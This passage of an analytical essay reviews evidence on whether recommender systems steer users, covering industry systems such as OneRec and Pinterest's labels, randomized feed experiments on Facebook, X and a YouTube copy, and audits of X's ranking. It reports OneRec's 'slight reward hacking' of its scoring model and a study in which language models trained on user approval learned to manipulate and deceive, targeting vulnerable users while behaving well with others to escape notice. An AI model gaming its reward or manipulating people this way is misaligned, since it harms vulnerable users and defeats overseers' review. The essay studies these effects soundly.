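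Cai and colleagues treat retention as a sign of satisfaction, which it often is. But the system gets the same reward whether a person returns sooner out of compulsive habit or because the videos were good.

### Reinforcement learning that looks no further than one video

Kuaishou's next major system, OneRec, uses reinforcement learning more heavily but doesn't plan ahead in the same way. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a generative recommender that gives every existing video a three-symbol code. A model built much like a language model takes a person's viewing history as input and generates the code of a video to show next, rather than generating a new video. This replaces the separate stages of gathering candidates and ranking them.

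During reinforcement learning, OneRec generates 512 candidate videos for a user. A second model scores each one by how likely the user is to click on it, like it, watch it for a long time and so on. Training then makes OneRec more likely to generate the videos with above-average scores. Each score covers a single video and excludes anything the user does afterwards.

The method therefore only resembles long-horizon optimisation. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), who work at the Russian social media company VK, make the same criticism in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*. They say that OneRec and a similar system achieve consistency with the scoring model "rather than optimize long-term reward". OneRec can use up to 100,000 videos from a person's history, so it is well placed to detect a change in taste, but this part of its training does not reward it for causing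 one.

The software was exploiting the scoring model in what the report calls "slight reward hacking", which is different from the behaviour that worries Russell. When OneRec learned from its own latest choices rather than an earlier version's, the predicted chance that people would watch its videos rose by 5.6%. Their actual watch time rose by only 0.8%, and their time in the app by 0.04%.

OneRec also began to show more videos from content farms, which mostly repost and clip other people's material. Kuaishou's engineers then reduced the reward for these videos whenever they exceeded a chosen share of the feed. People saw 9.6% fewer of them, and watch time held steady. This is good evidence that the feed is a tool, since the engineers identified an unwanted effect and corrected it by changing the reward.

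Later versions have mostly kept to short-term signals. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) adds training on users' real reactions to videos they have seen, which increased time in the app more than training on predicted scores. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) adds components for watch time, sharing and new videos. In a seven-day test in Brazil, it raised seven-day retention by 0.19%, but this doesn't show that the system was rewarded for retention, because good short-term recommendations can also bring people back. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, November 2026) still uses reinforcement learning to choose the next item, with rewards from a fixed scoring model.

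*SWIM* (2026) describes a system with a somewhat longer time horizon. At the last stage of Kuaishou's main feed, the system compares about 70 possible lists of videos and picks one. Its training signal comes from the whole session.

Matveev and colleagues built a music recommender that comes much closer to planning in the everyday sense. Before recommending a song, it can simulate how the listener would respond to that song and the ones after it, then choose the song with the best total predicted response. So far they have tested it only on recorded data, with another model generating the listener's future responses.

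### Looking ahead without reinforcement learning

A recommender can also have a longer horizon without reinforcement learning. Pinterest's engineers wanted to increase long-term use but found reinforcement learning hard to run across several feeds, so they used the alternative described in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026).

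The engineers started with people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day a week for two weeks. About 4% of them used it on at least three days a week for the next two weeks. The engineers looked for behaviour that came before this jump. Saving posts and exploring related ones in depth predicted it, but skimming many categories did not, once the engineers allowed for how much people had seen. These are correlations, and people who save a lot of posts may already have been starting to use Pinterest more.

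The engineers then turned the predictors into training labels. One label adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation during the rest of the session, with later ones counting for less. An ordinary prediction model learns to forecast this total, and the forecast is added to the weighted sum along with the predictions of immediate responses. A post therefore gets credit for changing what somebody wants to save twenty minutes later.

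Another label penalised posts that people opened and abandoned within a second. The first results looked good, and only longer measurement showed that less active users were coming back less often. The engineers traced this to using the same cut-off for everyone. They shortened it to half a second for less active users, and the trend turned positive.

The live results from these companies are small in percentage terms:

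| System | How late a response can still count | Result in live tests |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook notifications (Gauci and colleagues) | Long term, length not stated | More activity, no figure given |
| YouTube's REINFORCE recommender (Chen and colleagues) | 4–10 hours | Viewing time +0.85%, not due to the horizon |
| SlateQ on YouTube (Ie and colleagues) | Up to an undisclosed number of days | More engagement per session, no figure given |
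| Kuaishou's retention system (Cai and colleagues) | All future visits, discounted | App openings +0.45%, daily users +0.2% |
| OneRec (*OneRec Technical Report*) | One video | Time in app +0.54%, or +1.24% on a lighter version of the app |
| Kuaishou's list selection (*SWIM*) | One session | Time in app +0.35% |
| Pinterest's label for deeper sessions (Wang and colleagues) | Rest of the session | Successful sessions +0.36%, weekly users +0.1% |

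On apps of this size, a small percentage increase in use amounts to many hours. Kuaishou's main feed has more than 400 million daily users, who spend an average of over two hours a day in the app. A 0.35% increase is about 25 seconds a day per user, or 2.8 million hours a day in total if everyone had the new version.

Companies have optimised live products for long-term responses, as in Facebook's notifications, SlateQ and Kuaishou's retention system. YouTube's REINFORCE recommender and Pinterest's labels do so over hours or a single session. Whether a system uses reinforcement learning is a poor guide to how far ahead it optimises, since OneRec uses it without a long horizon, while Pinterest looks further ahead with no reinforcement learning. To find out whether a system has an incentive to steer users, an outsider should ask which later responses count towards the reward.

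### When the software also writes the content

A recommender can steer people only with items somebody has already made, while software that writes its own items can tailor them to each person.

Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, already runs a modest version of this. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a language model that writes suggested searches for the site's homepage. In a thirty-day test, orders that Taobao attributed to these suggestions rose by 10.3%, and seven-day retention rose by 3.7%. The model also learns from clicks every day, and these daily updates increased the click rate in a separate ten-day test.

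A click is a short-term reward, so this is not evidence of planning. But some caution is warranted because the model is updated daily, and Krueger and colleagues found that an outer loop can expose a hidden incentive. A manipulative suggestion can appear without anyone writing it if the model tries enough wordings and learns from the ones people click.

The best evidence of what language models learn from users' approval comes from an experiment with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback such as a thumbs up, in settings meant to resemble practical use. The models reliably learned to get approval through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving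 appropriately with everyone else.

This would make the behaviour hard to catch. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable person, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has about a 36% chance of seeing none of them. Most averages would also look fine, because the other 98% of conversations would. The pattern resembles Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, in which the recommender left centrists alone because nothing it did could change them. Here the software also generated its own text, and it didn't need a long horizon, since manipulation can get a thumbs up within a single conversation.

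The users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers decided how many would be vulnerable and what would work on them. A real person might see through the flattery, complain to a friend or stop using the product, and a company would notice if enough people did. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but not how many real users would reward it or how strongly.

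### Catching a live system in the act

The published designs provide part of the evidence that these systems have an incentive to steer users. Several live systems have credited recommendations for users' later responses and kept records that would show a change in their tastes. The rest of the evidence would have to come from behaviour, and the usual measurements are ambiguous.

In Kuaishou's retention test, the gain in app openings grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply until about day 100. Cai and colleagues attribute this to continued training, which is quite plausible. But the same curve could appear if the software stayed much the same and its users gradually formed a habit.

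Kuaishou could separate these explanations by giving the day-100 version to people who had never had it. If they began opening the app 0.45% more often straight away, the software had improved. If the gain took months to build up again, the users were probably changing. The company could also return some long-term users to the old system and see whether their behaviour reverted.

Even a lasting change would establish only a preference shift, which can happen without any incentive to steer. To show that a system had learned to change people, researchers would need something like this:

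1. Train two versions of the recommender that differ only in whether later responses count, as YouTube did for SlateQ.
2. Find items that the long-horizon version promotes even though they get less engagement at the time.
3. Show these items to a random group of users, then offer that group and a control group the same neutral selection and compare what they choose.
4. Retrain the long-horizon version without credit for responses that come from the changed tastes, and check whether it stops promoting the items.

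The third step would show that the items change people, and the fourth would show that the system chose those items for that effect. The fourth is much harder, because engineers would have to estimate what each user would have done if their tastes had not changed. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues' method for predicting preference shifts was designed to make such estimates, but it depends on a model of the user that may be wrong.

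None of the live results described above comes from a comparison like this. They are mostly measurements of visits, time spent and clicks, which would rise whether a system served people's tastes better or changed them.

Pinterest comes closest, because one of its rewards favours a change in what people engage with. If a user engages with a post unlike their established interests, the post counts double in training. In a live test, Wang and colleagues found that this increased the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content by 0.18%. They describe the aim as "expanding user intent". The engineers chose this goal openly, so the operator is using its software to influence users, and the software has not developed a strategy that nobody intended. The change in engagement may not even reflect a change in preferences, since somebody who saves her first picture of a vegetable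 garden may have wanted one for years and never thought to look for it on Pinterest.

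## What happens to people when the feed is changed

Visits, clicks and time spent are a poor guide to what users come to believe, so academics have randomly assigned people to different feeds and surveyed them afterwards. The assignment has to be random because people who like a ranked feed may already differ from people who avoid one.

### Turning the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

Around the 2020 US election, researchers at Meta and independent academics ran several experiments on consenting users. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the default ranking with a chronological feed for a random sample of users and followed those users for three months. A news report, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023), put the number of volunteers at around 40,000.

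The change greatly reduced the time people spent on both apps and substantially altered what they saw. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But there was no significant change in people's political knowledge, in how far apart they stood on the issues, or in affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike the other party compared with their own.

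Two companion experiments reduced the number of reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources. Neither changed political attitudes, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Andy Guess.

These results count against the idea that a ranked feed sustains its users' opinions from day to day, since the opinions did not change when the ranking was removed. They are weaker evidence about how people formed those opinions. The volunteers had used a ranked feed before the study, and three months without it might not undo any effect it had. The switch also changed several things at once, so seeing less incivility might have offset seeing more politics. Outside researchers have since questioned whether Facebook's ranking was working normally during the study.

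### Turning the ranking on at X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment on X that tested the change in both directions. X already let users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed, so the researchers didn't need the company's cooperation. The survey firm YouGov recruited active American users in July 2023, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to their assigned feed and returning for a second survey. About 85% said they had kept to it always or most of the time.

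Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had previously used the ranked feed, X's default, and 1,206 had used the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one turning ranking on for people used to the chronological feed and one turning it off for people used to the ranked feed.

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked | Effect of switching on, in points | Effect of switching off, in points |
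|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Took an unfavourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

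(Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

All the effects of switching on in this table are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, though the margin of error means the true effect could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21. The estimated effect of switching off was a shift of 0.017, also in a conservative direction but not statistically significant. That estimate comes from the larger of the two groups and is precise enough to rule out a liberal shift close to 0.12.

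The shift seems to have hardened some views more than it converted opponents. It came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, although the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably. Views of the Trump investigations changed mainly among his more loyal supporters. Party allegiance, affective polarisation and well-being did not change detectably. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may move faster than political identities, which might take much longer than seven weeks to shift.

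Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The most striking change is the fall in posts from news outlets, which was 58% when the researchers compared each user's feeds with each other. This was much bigger than the change in political balance. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by about two to one in the ranked feed, because 46% of participants were Democrats and only 21% were Republicans. X's ranking was "promoting conservative content" only compared with what the same people would have seen in chronological order.

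### Why switching off did so little

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. The ranked feed showed users more activists of both kinds, up 3.1 points for liberals and 2.8 for conservatives. But people who had switched to it then followed additional conservative activists and no additional liberal ones.

Those follows remain after the ranking is turned off, so somebody who discovers an activist through the ranking and follows him will keep seeing his posts. At the end of the study, the researchers looked at what participants' chronological feeds contained. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, those who had spent seven weeks on the ranked one had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had not. If Facebook and Instagram work similarly, Guess and colleagues may have removed the ranking while leaving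 in place the list of accounts that it had helped to build.

Other experiments fit this account. Facebook users who gave up the site in 2018 became less politically polarised, and giving it up removed both the ranking and the accounts they followed. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers used quizzes with rewards to get young American adults to follow particular video creators during the 2024 elections. Following progressive-minded creators moved their policy attitudes to the left. This is evidence that followed accounts can change opinions, but the shift was in the opposite direction to the one X's feed produced, and the experiment didn't test whether a recommender would have led people to those creators.

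There is less direct evidence on follows than on opinions, because only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed. The rise from 8.0% to 11.7% is therefore a difference of about ten people.

The asymmetry may also reflect differences between the two groups of users. X users have to choose the chronological feed deliberately, and those who had done so were older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other and got much the same results, but reweighting can adjust only for traits that a survey has measured. People who choose a chronological feed may have a stronger desire for control, for instance, and may react differently when they lose it. If so, even if the 76% who already had the ranked feed had never seen it before, turning it on might have had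 little effect on them.

The cleanest remedy would be to assign new users to one feed or the other when they join. An outside researcher can't easily do that, though an operator could.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching users between a company's two feeds changes everything about the feed at once, but a narrower experiment can isolate the effect of one kind of post. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024, later published in *Science*) wrote a browser extension that intercepted X's ranked feed and reordered it before the user saw it.

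A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. These posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three used for baseline measurements, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. For some participants, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so they saw 91% fewer of them. For others, it inserted extra hostile posts that matched their politics, so they saw 23% more. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

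Participants then rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be anything from nearly zero to four degrees. But the opposite interventions had opposite effects, which strengthens the evidence. People also felt angrier and sadder while scrolling through more hostile feeds, and less so with milder ones, though these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

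Piccardi and colleagues compare the two-degree effect to about three years of the long rise in partisan hostility in America. This comparison makes the result of a one-week experiment sound large. They measured the effect the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long it lasted.

The researchers also report no significant effect on engagement, and suggest that platforms could adopt this kind of ranking at little cost. The data support this only weakly. People with milder feeds liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and the study was too small to distinguish that drop of about a sixth from chance. If real, a drop that large would matter to companies that launch changes for gains of a fraction of a percent.

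A much longer experiment offers better evidence on the downsides of changing the feed. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 participants. They compared five new rankings with a control group. Two favoured posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties. A fourth added posts that defied political stereotypes, and a fifth added news from credible outlets.

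Taken together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. They reduced a broader index of affective polarisation by a tiny 0.03 standard deviations. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so making a feed less divisive does not necessarily reduce its use. The researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and participants reported slightly fewer good experiences on the sites.

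Stray and colleagues expect that the effects would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking itself. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones.

The most likely reason these experiments changed affective polarisation, when neither chronological feed had, is that they targeted it. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one removes some hostile posts along with many other posts, and may add new hostile ones.

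### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Video recommendations have a worse reputation than ranked posts, but the experimental evidence against them is weaker. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments between 2021 and 2024.

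In three of these, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. The researchers took the recommendations from YouTube but altered the mix. In the balanced version, two of the four videos agreed with the one just watched and two disagreed. In the slanted version, three agreed and one disagreed.

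The slant raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose to watch by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. Choosing at random would have produced a change of about 12 points, so much of the effect came from which videos were offered. People also favoured videos from their own side, but by only 4 or 5 points more than chance.

Opinions hardly moved. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the differences were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were in one of the two minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 points more conservative and moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 points more conservative.

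The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" by showing people fixed sequences of videos on the minimum wage. Some sequences became steadily more extreme and others stayed at the same level. The escalation made no detectable difference. Whether the videos were liberal or conservative did shift moderates a little, so the method could detect an effect.

An average session lasted 23 minutes, so these results can't rule out a slow change over months, or a strong effect on a small number of susceptible people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and add that opinions might be easier to change on less familiar subjects. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated system needed half a session of probing and provocation before its strategy began to work. The site in these experiments could not have learned such a strategy, because its recommendations ignored each person's viewing history. The experiments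 are good evidence against the claim that a few slanted suggestions quickly radicalise ordinary viewers, but they did not test a recommender that adapts to each viewer.

### Where X's conservative tilt came from

Of all these studies, the X experiment has the clearest evidence that a company's own feed changed political opinions. Elon Musk, who had owned the company for less than a year when the experiment ran, might have had the feed altered to favour conservative posts. The software might instead have learned that conservative posts got more responses, or there might have been a larger number of popular conservative posts.

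Twitter's ranking already leaned right before Musk bought the company. When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on the chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, nearly two million active accounts, with users who had the ranked feed. For the tweets of politicians in seven countries between April and August 2020, they calculated:

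amplification = (share of ranked users reached ÷ share of chronological users reached) − 1

If a party's tweets reached 10% of the chronological group and 20% of the ranked group, its amplification was 100%. In six of the seven countries, all except Germany, the main right-wing party had significantly more amplification than the main left-wing one. Amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals in Canada, and 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour in Britain.

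Individual right-wing politicians had no significant advantage over individual left-wing ones. Both findings can be true because audiences overlap. Suppose ranking doubles every politician's audience from 10 people to 20. If two right-wing politicians gain different people, their party's reach rises from 20 to 40, while two left-wing politicians who gain the same 10 people raise their party's reach only from 20 to 30.

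Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones, which does not fit well with Russell's suggestion that recommenders favour political extremes. Huszár and colleagues did not settle what caused the right-wing advantage, but suggested that parties might use Twitter differently. They also studied only what people saw and not what they came to believe, although a group that had never had a ranked feed would have been ideal for testing effects on belief too.

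Because there was already a tilt earlier, Musk probably doesn't fully explain the later one, but he may have added to it. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023, using 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning participants with similar backgrounds. Musk's tweets appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and the ranked feeds of 179. The ranked feeds also showed right-leaning accounts in general to more people, and left-leaning accounts to fewer, than the chronological feeds did.

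The researchers then looked for traits that predicted which accounts gained. The strongest predictor was whether Musk had replied to the account or retweeted it since buying the company. Posting tweets likely to stir up conflict also helped, while linking to other websites hurt, which may be part of the reason news outlets did so badly. After accounting for these traits, right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones. They had gained because they posted more agitating tweets and because Musk paid them more attention. He had interacted with 99 of them, about twice as many as expected if politics made no difference.

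Some of the tilt remains in that analysis, because left-leaning accounts still lost reach compared with neutral ones. The analysis also can't establish causation, since Musk may have replied to certain accounts because they were already doing well in ranked feeds, including his own. The data also come from the weeks when his tweets received a thousandfold boost, some months before Gauthier and colleagues began their experiment.

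A ranked feed could change the political mix of posts that users see even if the ranking did not depend on a post's politics, because it adds posts from accounts they don't follow. In the X experiment, only 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds were conservative, so almost any mixture from the wider site would have raised that share, which rose to 9.3% in the ranked feed. Republicans and independents are a better test, because the conservative share in their chronological feeds was already 52.4%, and it still rose to 54.2%. Adding posts at random would raise their share only if the wider site was more conservative than their own feeds. It may have been, and the rise is small, but this gives some reason to suspect that the ranking itself favoured conservative posts.

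The explanations are also hard to separate. If right-leaning accounts post more agitating tweets and the ranking promotes them, the tilt depends on both, and on whoever decided how much a reply should count. X could separate the explanations by ranking the same posts again without the owner's exceptions, or with different weights, and measuring how much of the tilt remained.

What people post also changes over time, and experiments on individual users miss this. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which posts will spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. Moving a few thousand users to a chronological feed doesn't change what politicians and activists write, so these experiments miss the effect, as A/B tests do. The Polish party whose posts became 80% negative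 after Facebook's 2018 change would have looked just as negative to someone reading them in chronological order.

### An effect on users is not an aim

If X's software promoted conservative posts only because it predicted that people would respond to them, users' opinions could have shifted as Gauthier and colleagues found without the shift improving the software's score. A formula that adds up the predicted responses to each post would have promoted the same posts even if they had not changed anyone's opinions. The posts in X's ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, which is what such a formula should produce.

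The experiment couldn't test whether X's software works this way, because it changed which feed people got but not X's objective. The new follows could give the software an incentive to steer, but only if its training credits a recommendation with the extra responses that a new follow brings later.

The results are equally poor evidence of what the owner wanted. They would please an owner who hoped to make Americans more conservative, as well as one with no interest in politics, because the ranked feed also raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, which is a sufficient commercial reason to keep it.

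We know the aim of the reranking experiments because the researchers registered their plans beforehand. They tried to change how people felt about the other party and had a slight effect, so whoever controls a ranking can evidently do this on purpose. Liu and colleagues also slanted their recommendations on purpose, but opinions barely moved. Similarly, the null result at Facebook doesn't rule out that its recommender had an incentive to change people, because software can be rewarded for changing its users and still have little effect on them.

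## What outsiders can find out about a proprietary ranking system

X's engineers could investigate their feed's conservative tilt by ranking the same posts again with different weights. People outside the company can't, so they have to rely on audits, which are studies of a ranking system's behaviour made from outside or with access that the operator grants. Audits are quite good for finding out what a feed shows people, but much worse for finding out why it shows them that.

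### Three possible causes of one tilt

In an invented example, two political sides, Orange and Purple, post equally often, and every user follows equal numbers of accounts from each. Orange therefore supplies 50% of the posts in the chronological feed, but an average of 60% across users' ranked feeds. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each side's share of a ranked feed is proportional to the average score of its posts.

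An engineer may have boosted Orange by hand. If the model predicts the same response to both sides and every post scores 0.10, multiplying Orange's scores by 1.5 raises them to 0.15 and gives Orange a share of 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.10) = 60%.

Alternatively, the model may have learned that Orange's posts get more replies. Suppose that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 5, and that posts from both sides have a 5% chance of a like. If Orange's posts have a 2% chance of a reply and Purple's have a 1% chance, the scores are:

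Orange = 0.05 + (5 × 0.02) = 0.15

Purple = 0.05 + (5 × 0.01) = 0.10

Orange again gets 60% of the feed, although nobody at the company has thought about politics at all.

The average feed may also lean towards one side because more users prefer it, even if the software treats both sides identically. Suppose people who have mostly clicked on Orange's posts get a feed that is 80% Orange, and people who have mostly clicked on Purple's get one that is 20% Orange. If two-thirds of users prefer Orange, the average feed is (2/3 × 80%) + (1/3 × 20%) = 60% Orange.

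Somebody who knows only the overall shares will find 50% and 60% in every case. The operator could tell the explanations apart with a scoring log that records, for each request, the user's history, every candidate post, the predicted responses, the weights, any later adjustment and the final score. The table shows what the log would contain for users who have clicked on both sides equally.

| Cause of the tilt | Orange's score before adjustments | Purple's score before adjustments | Multiplier applied to Orange |
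|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set boost | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Learned engagement pattern | 0.15 | 0.10 | None |
| Users' past behaviour | 0.10 | 0.10 | None |

The log has to include the posts the system rejected, because an operator could also favour Orange by letting fewer of Purple's posts into the pool of candidates. Even then, one day's log may not be enough. If a boost had kept Orange's posts at the top of the screen for a year, they would have collected extra responses, and a model trained on those responses might go on favouring Orange after an engineer deleted the boost. In the new log, the preference for Orange would look learned, and only a dated history of code changes would reveal that it began with the boost.

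Even with that history, outsiders would not know why somebody chose to count a reply five times as much as a like. That person may have wanted more conversation, or may have known which side would benefit. To find out, outsiders would need memos and test results like the ones that leaked from Facebook.

X's tilt could have any of these causes, or a mixture. Users' past behaviour could contribute even though Democrats outnumbered Republicans in the X experiment, because Democrats who argue with conservative posts build up a history of engaging with them.

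### Test accounts and donated feeds

Researchers can audit a feed by running automated test accounts that watch, click or follow according to a script, and recording what the platform recommends. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots this way on YouTube. The method's main advantage is that the researchers decide each account's history.

In the invented example, an auditor could set up one account that clicks only on Orange's posts and another that clicks only on Purple's. If past behaviour explains the whole tilt, their feeds will be 80% and 20% Orange, which averages 50%. If Orange also has a 1.5-fold advantage in its scores, the ratio of Orange to Purple posts rises from 4:1 to 6:1 in the first feed, or 86% Orange, and from 1:4 to 1.5:4 in the second, or 27%. The average is then nearly 57%, so the auditor can tell that the system treats the two sides differently. But the auditor can't tell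 whether someone set the boost by hand or the system learned it from engagement, because both would produce the same two figures.

Test accounts also can't show how many real people have feeds like theirs. An account that watches every dieting video to the end may get an alarming feed that few real users see. A platform might detect that an account is automated and treat it differently.

Donated feeds solve the first of these problems. Volunteers install a browser extension that copies the posts the platform sends them, as Milli and colleagues' participants did on Twitter. Researchers can then compare a volunteer's ranked and chronological feeds from the same moment, which removes the effect of whom the volunteer follows. The comparison does not remove the effect of what the volunteer has clicked on, unless they donate that history as well.

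Volunteers may differ from other users, and a browser extension can't record what a phone app shows, which is a serious limitation for studying TikTok. The extension also copies only the posts the system chose. A researcher who finds few Purple posts in a donated feed can't tell whether the missing ones scored badly, were filtered out or never became candidates.

### A sudden jump in Musk's reach

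Timing can be a clue to a hand-set boost when outsiders can't see the scoring log. Such a boost takes effect when engineers release it, whereas people's tastes usually change more gradually. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic (2024) looked for a sudden change in *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election*. They collected the views, likes and retweets for posts by Elon Musk and other prominent accounts, then used a statistical test to find dates when the usual level shifted.

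Graham and Andrejevic found a break in engagement with Musk's posts around 13 July 2024, the day he endorsed Donald Trump for president. His posts then got 138% more views and 238% more retweets than before. Engagement rose for the other accounts too, but by less. Republican-leaning accounts gained more views than Democratic-leaning ones, but had no similar advantage in likes or retweets.

Graham and Andrejevic consider this evidence of a possible change to the algorithm in Musk's favour. The suspicion is reasonable, given the boost that Platformer reported in 2023. But 13 July was also the day a gunman shot at Trump during a rally, and Musk endorsed Trump within hours. Comparing Musk's account with others allows for a general surge of interest in politics, but not for extra interest in Musk because he had just taken sides in the election.

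The figures for Musk are also some evidence of real enthusiasm. If retweets rose to 3.38 times their old level and views to 2.38 times, retweets per view rose by about 42%. Showing his posts to people who don't care about them would normally lower that ratio. A ranking change better explains the figures for the Republican-leaning accounts, because they gained views without a matching gain in likes and retweets, although curious opponents could have had the same effect. A dated record of changes to X's ranking would show whether engineers altered anything that week.

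### An experiment that the operator can change

Researchers who work with the operator can avoid several of these problems by randomly assigning people to different feeds, including the phone app and using internal data. Guess and colleagues could do all three when they turned off the ranking for some Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 election. However, Meta still controlled the ranking for everyone else.

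After the election, while the experiment was still running, Meta made a series of temporary emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Chhandak Bagchi, Filippo Menczer and colleagues used a separate Facebook dataset on the links people saw and found that these changes had reduced misinformation in the ordinary ranked feed, which the experiment's control group used.

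This affects how to interpret the finding that people saw more posts from untrustworthy sources when the ranking was off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such sources normally supply 4% of a ranked feed and 3.5% of a chronological one. If emergency measures cut the ranked figure to 3% and leave the chronological one unchanged, ranking will appear to reduce exposure to misinformation when it normally increases it. Bagchi and colleagues thought readers could draw the wrong conclusion about Facebook's usual algorithm in this way.

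The random assignment remains sound because both groups used Facebook during the same weeks. The experiment still measured the difference between a chronological feed and the ranked feed of late 2020. The criticism is also weaker against the finding that political attitudes didn't change. It would account for that finding only if the ordinary ranking affected attitudes in a way that the emergency version did not. This is possible, but Bagchi and colleagues did not test it.

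Academics who run such a study need a dated list of every ranking change made during the study, and the right to publish it. Without that list, they may have valid results for a system that is no longer in use.

### The code that X has published

X has released more of its ranking code than any other major social network. Twitter published a first version in March 2023. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), Musk promised on 10 January 2026 to release a new version within a week, followed by updates every four weeks. The code appeared on 20 January. The update described in X's documentation is dated 15 May, almost four months later.

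The documentation describes a pipeline much like Instagram's. After the system gathers candidate posts, a model based on the design of Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI, predicts the chance of each of 15 actions for the weighted sum. These include liking, replying to or lingering on the post, and following, blocking or reporting its author.

X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. A hand-engineered feature is an input that an engineer chose, such as whether a post contains an image or how many followers its author has. The 2023 version used hundreds of these, according to heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. The new model learns from the sequence of a user's likes, replies and shares.

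That is a real change in how the model makes predictions, but the claim can easily obscure the fact that people still shape the feed. They decide which 15 actions count and by how much. Separate code lowers the scores of repeated authors, adjusts the scores of posts from strangers and removes old posts. The May update also attaches information such as engagement counts and "mutual follow scores" to each post. The documentation doesn't make clear whether the ranking model uses this information or it serves another purpose, such as placing advertisements.

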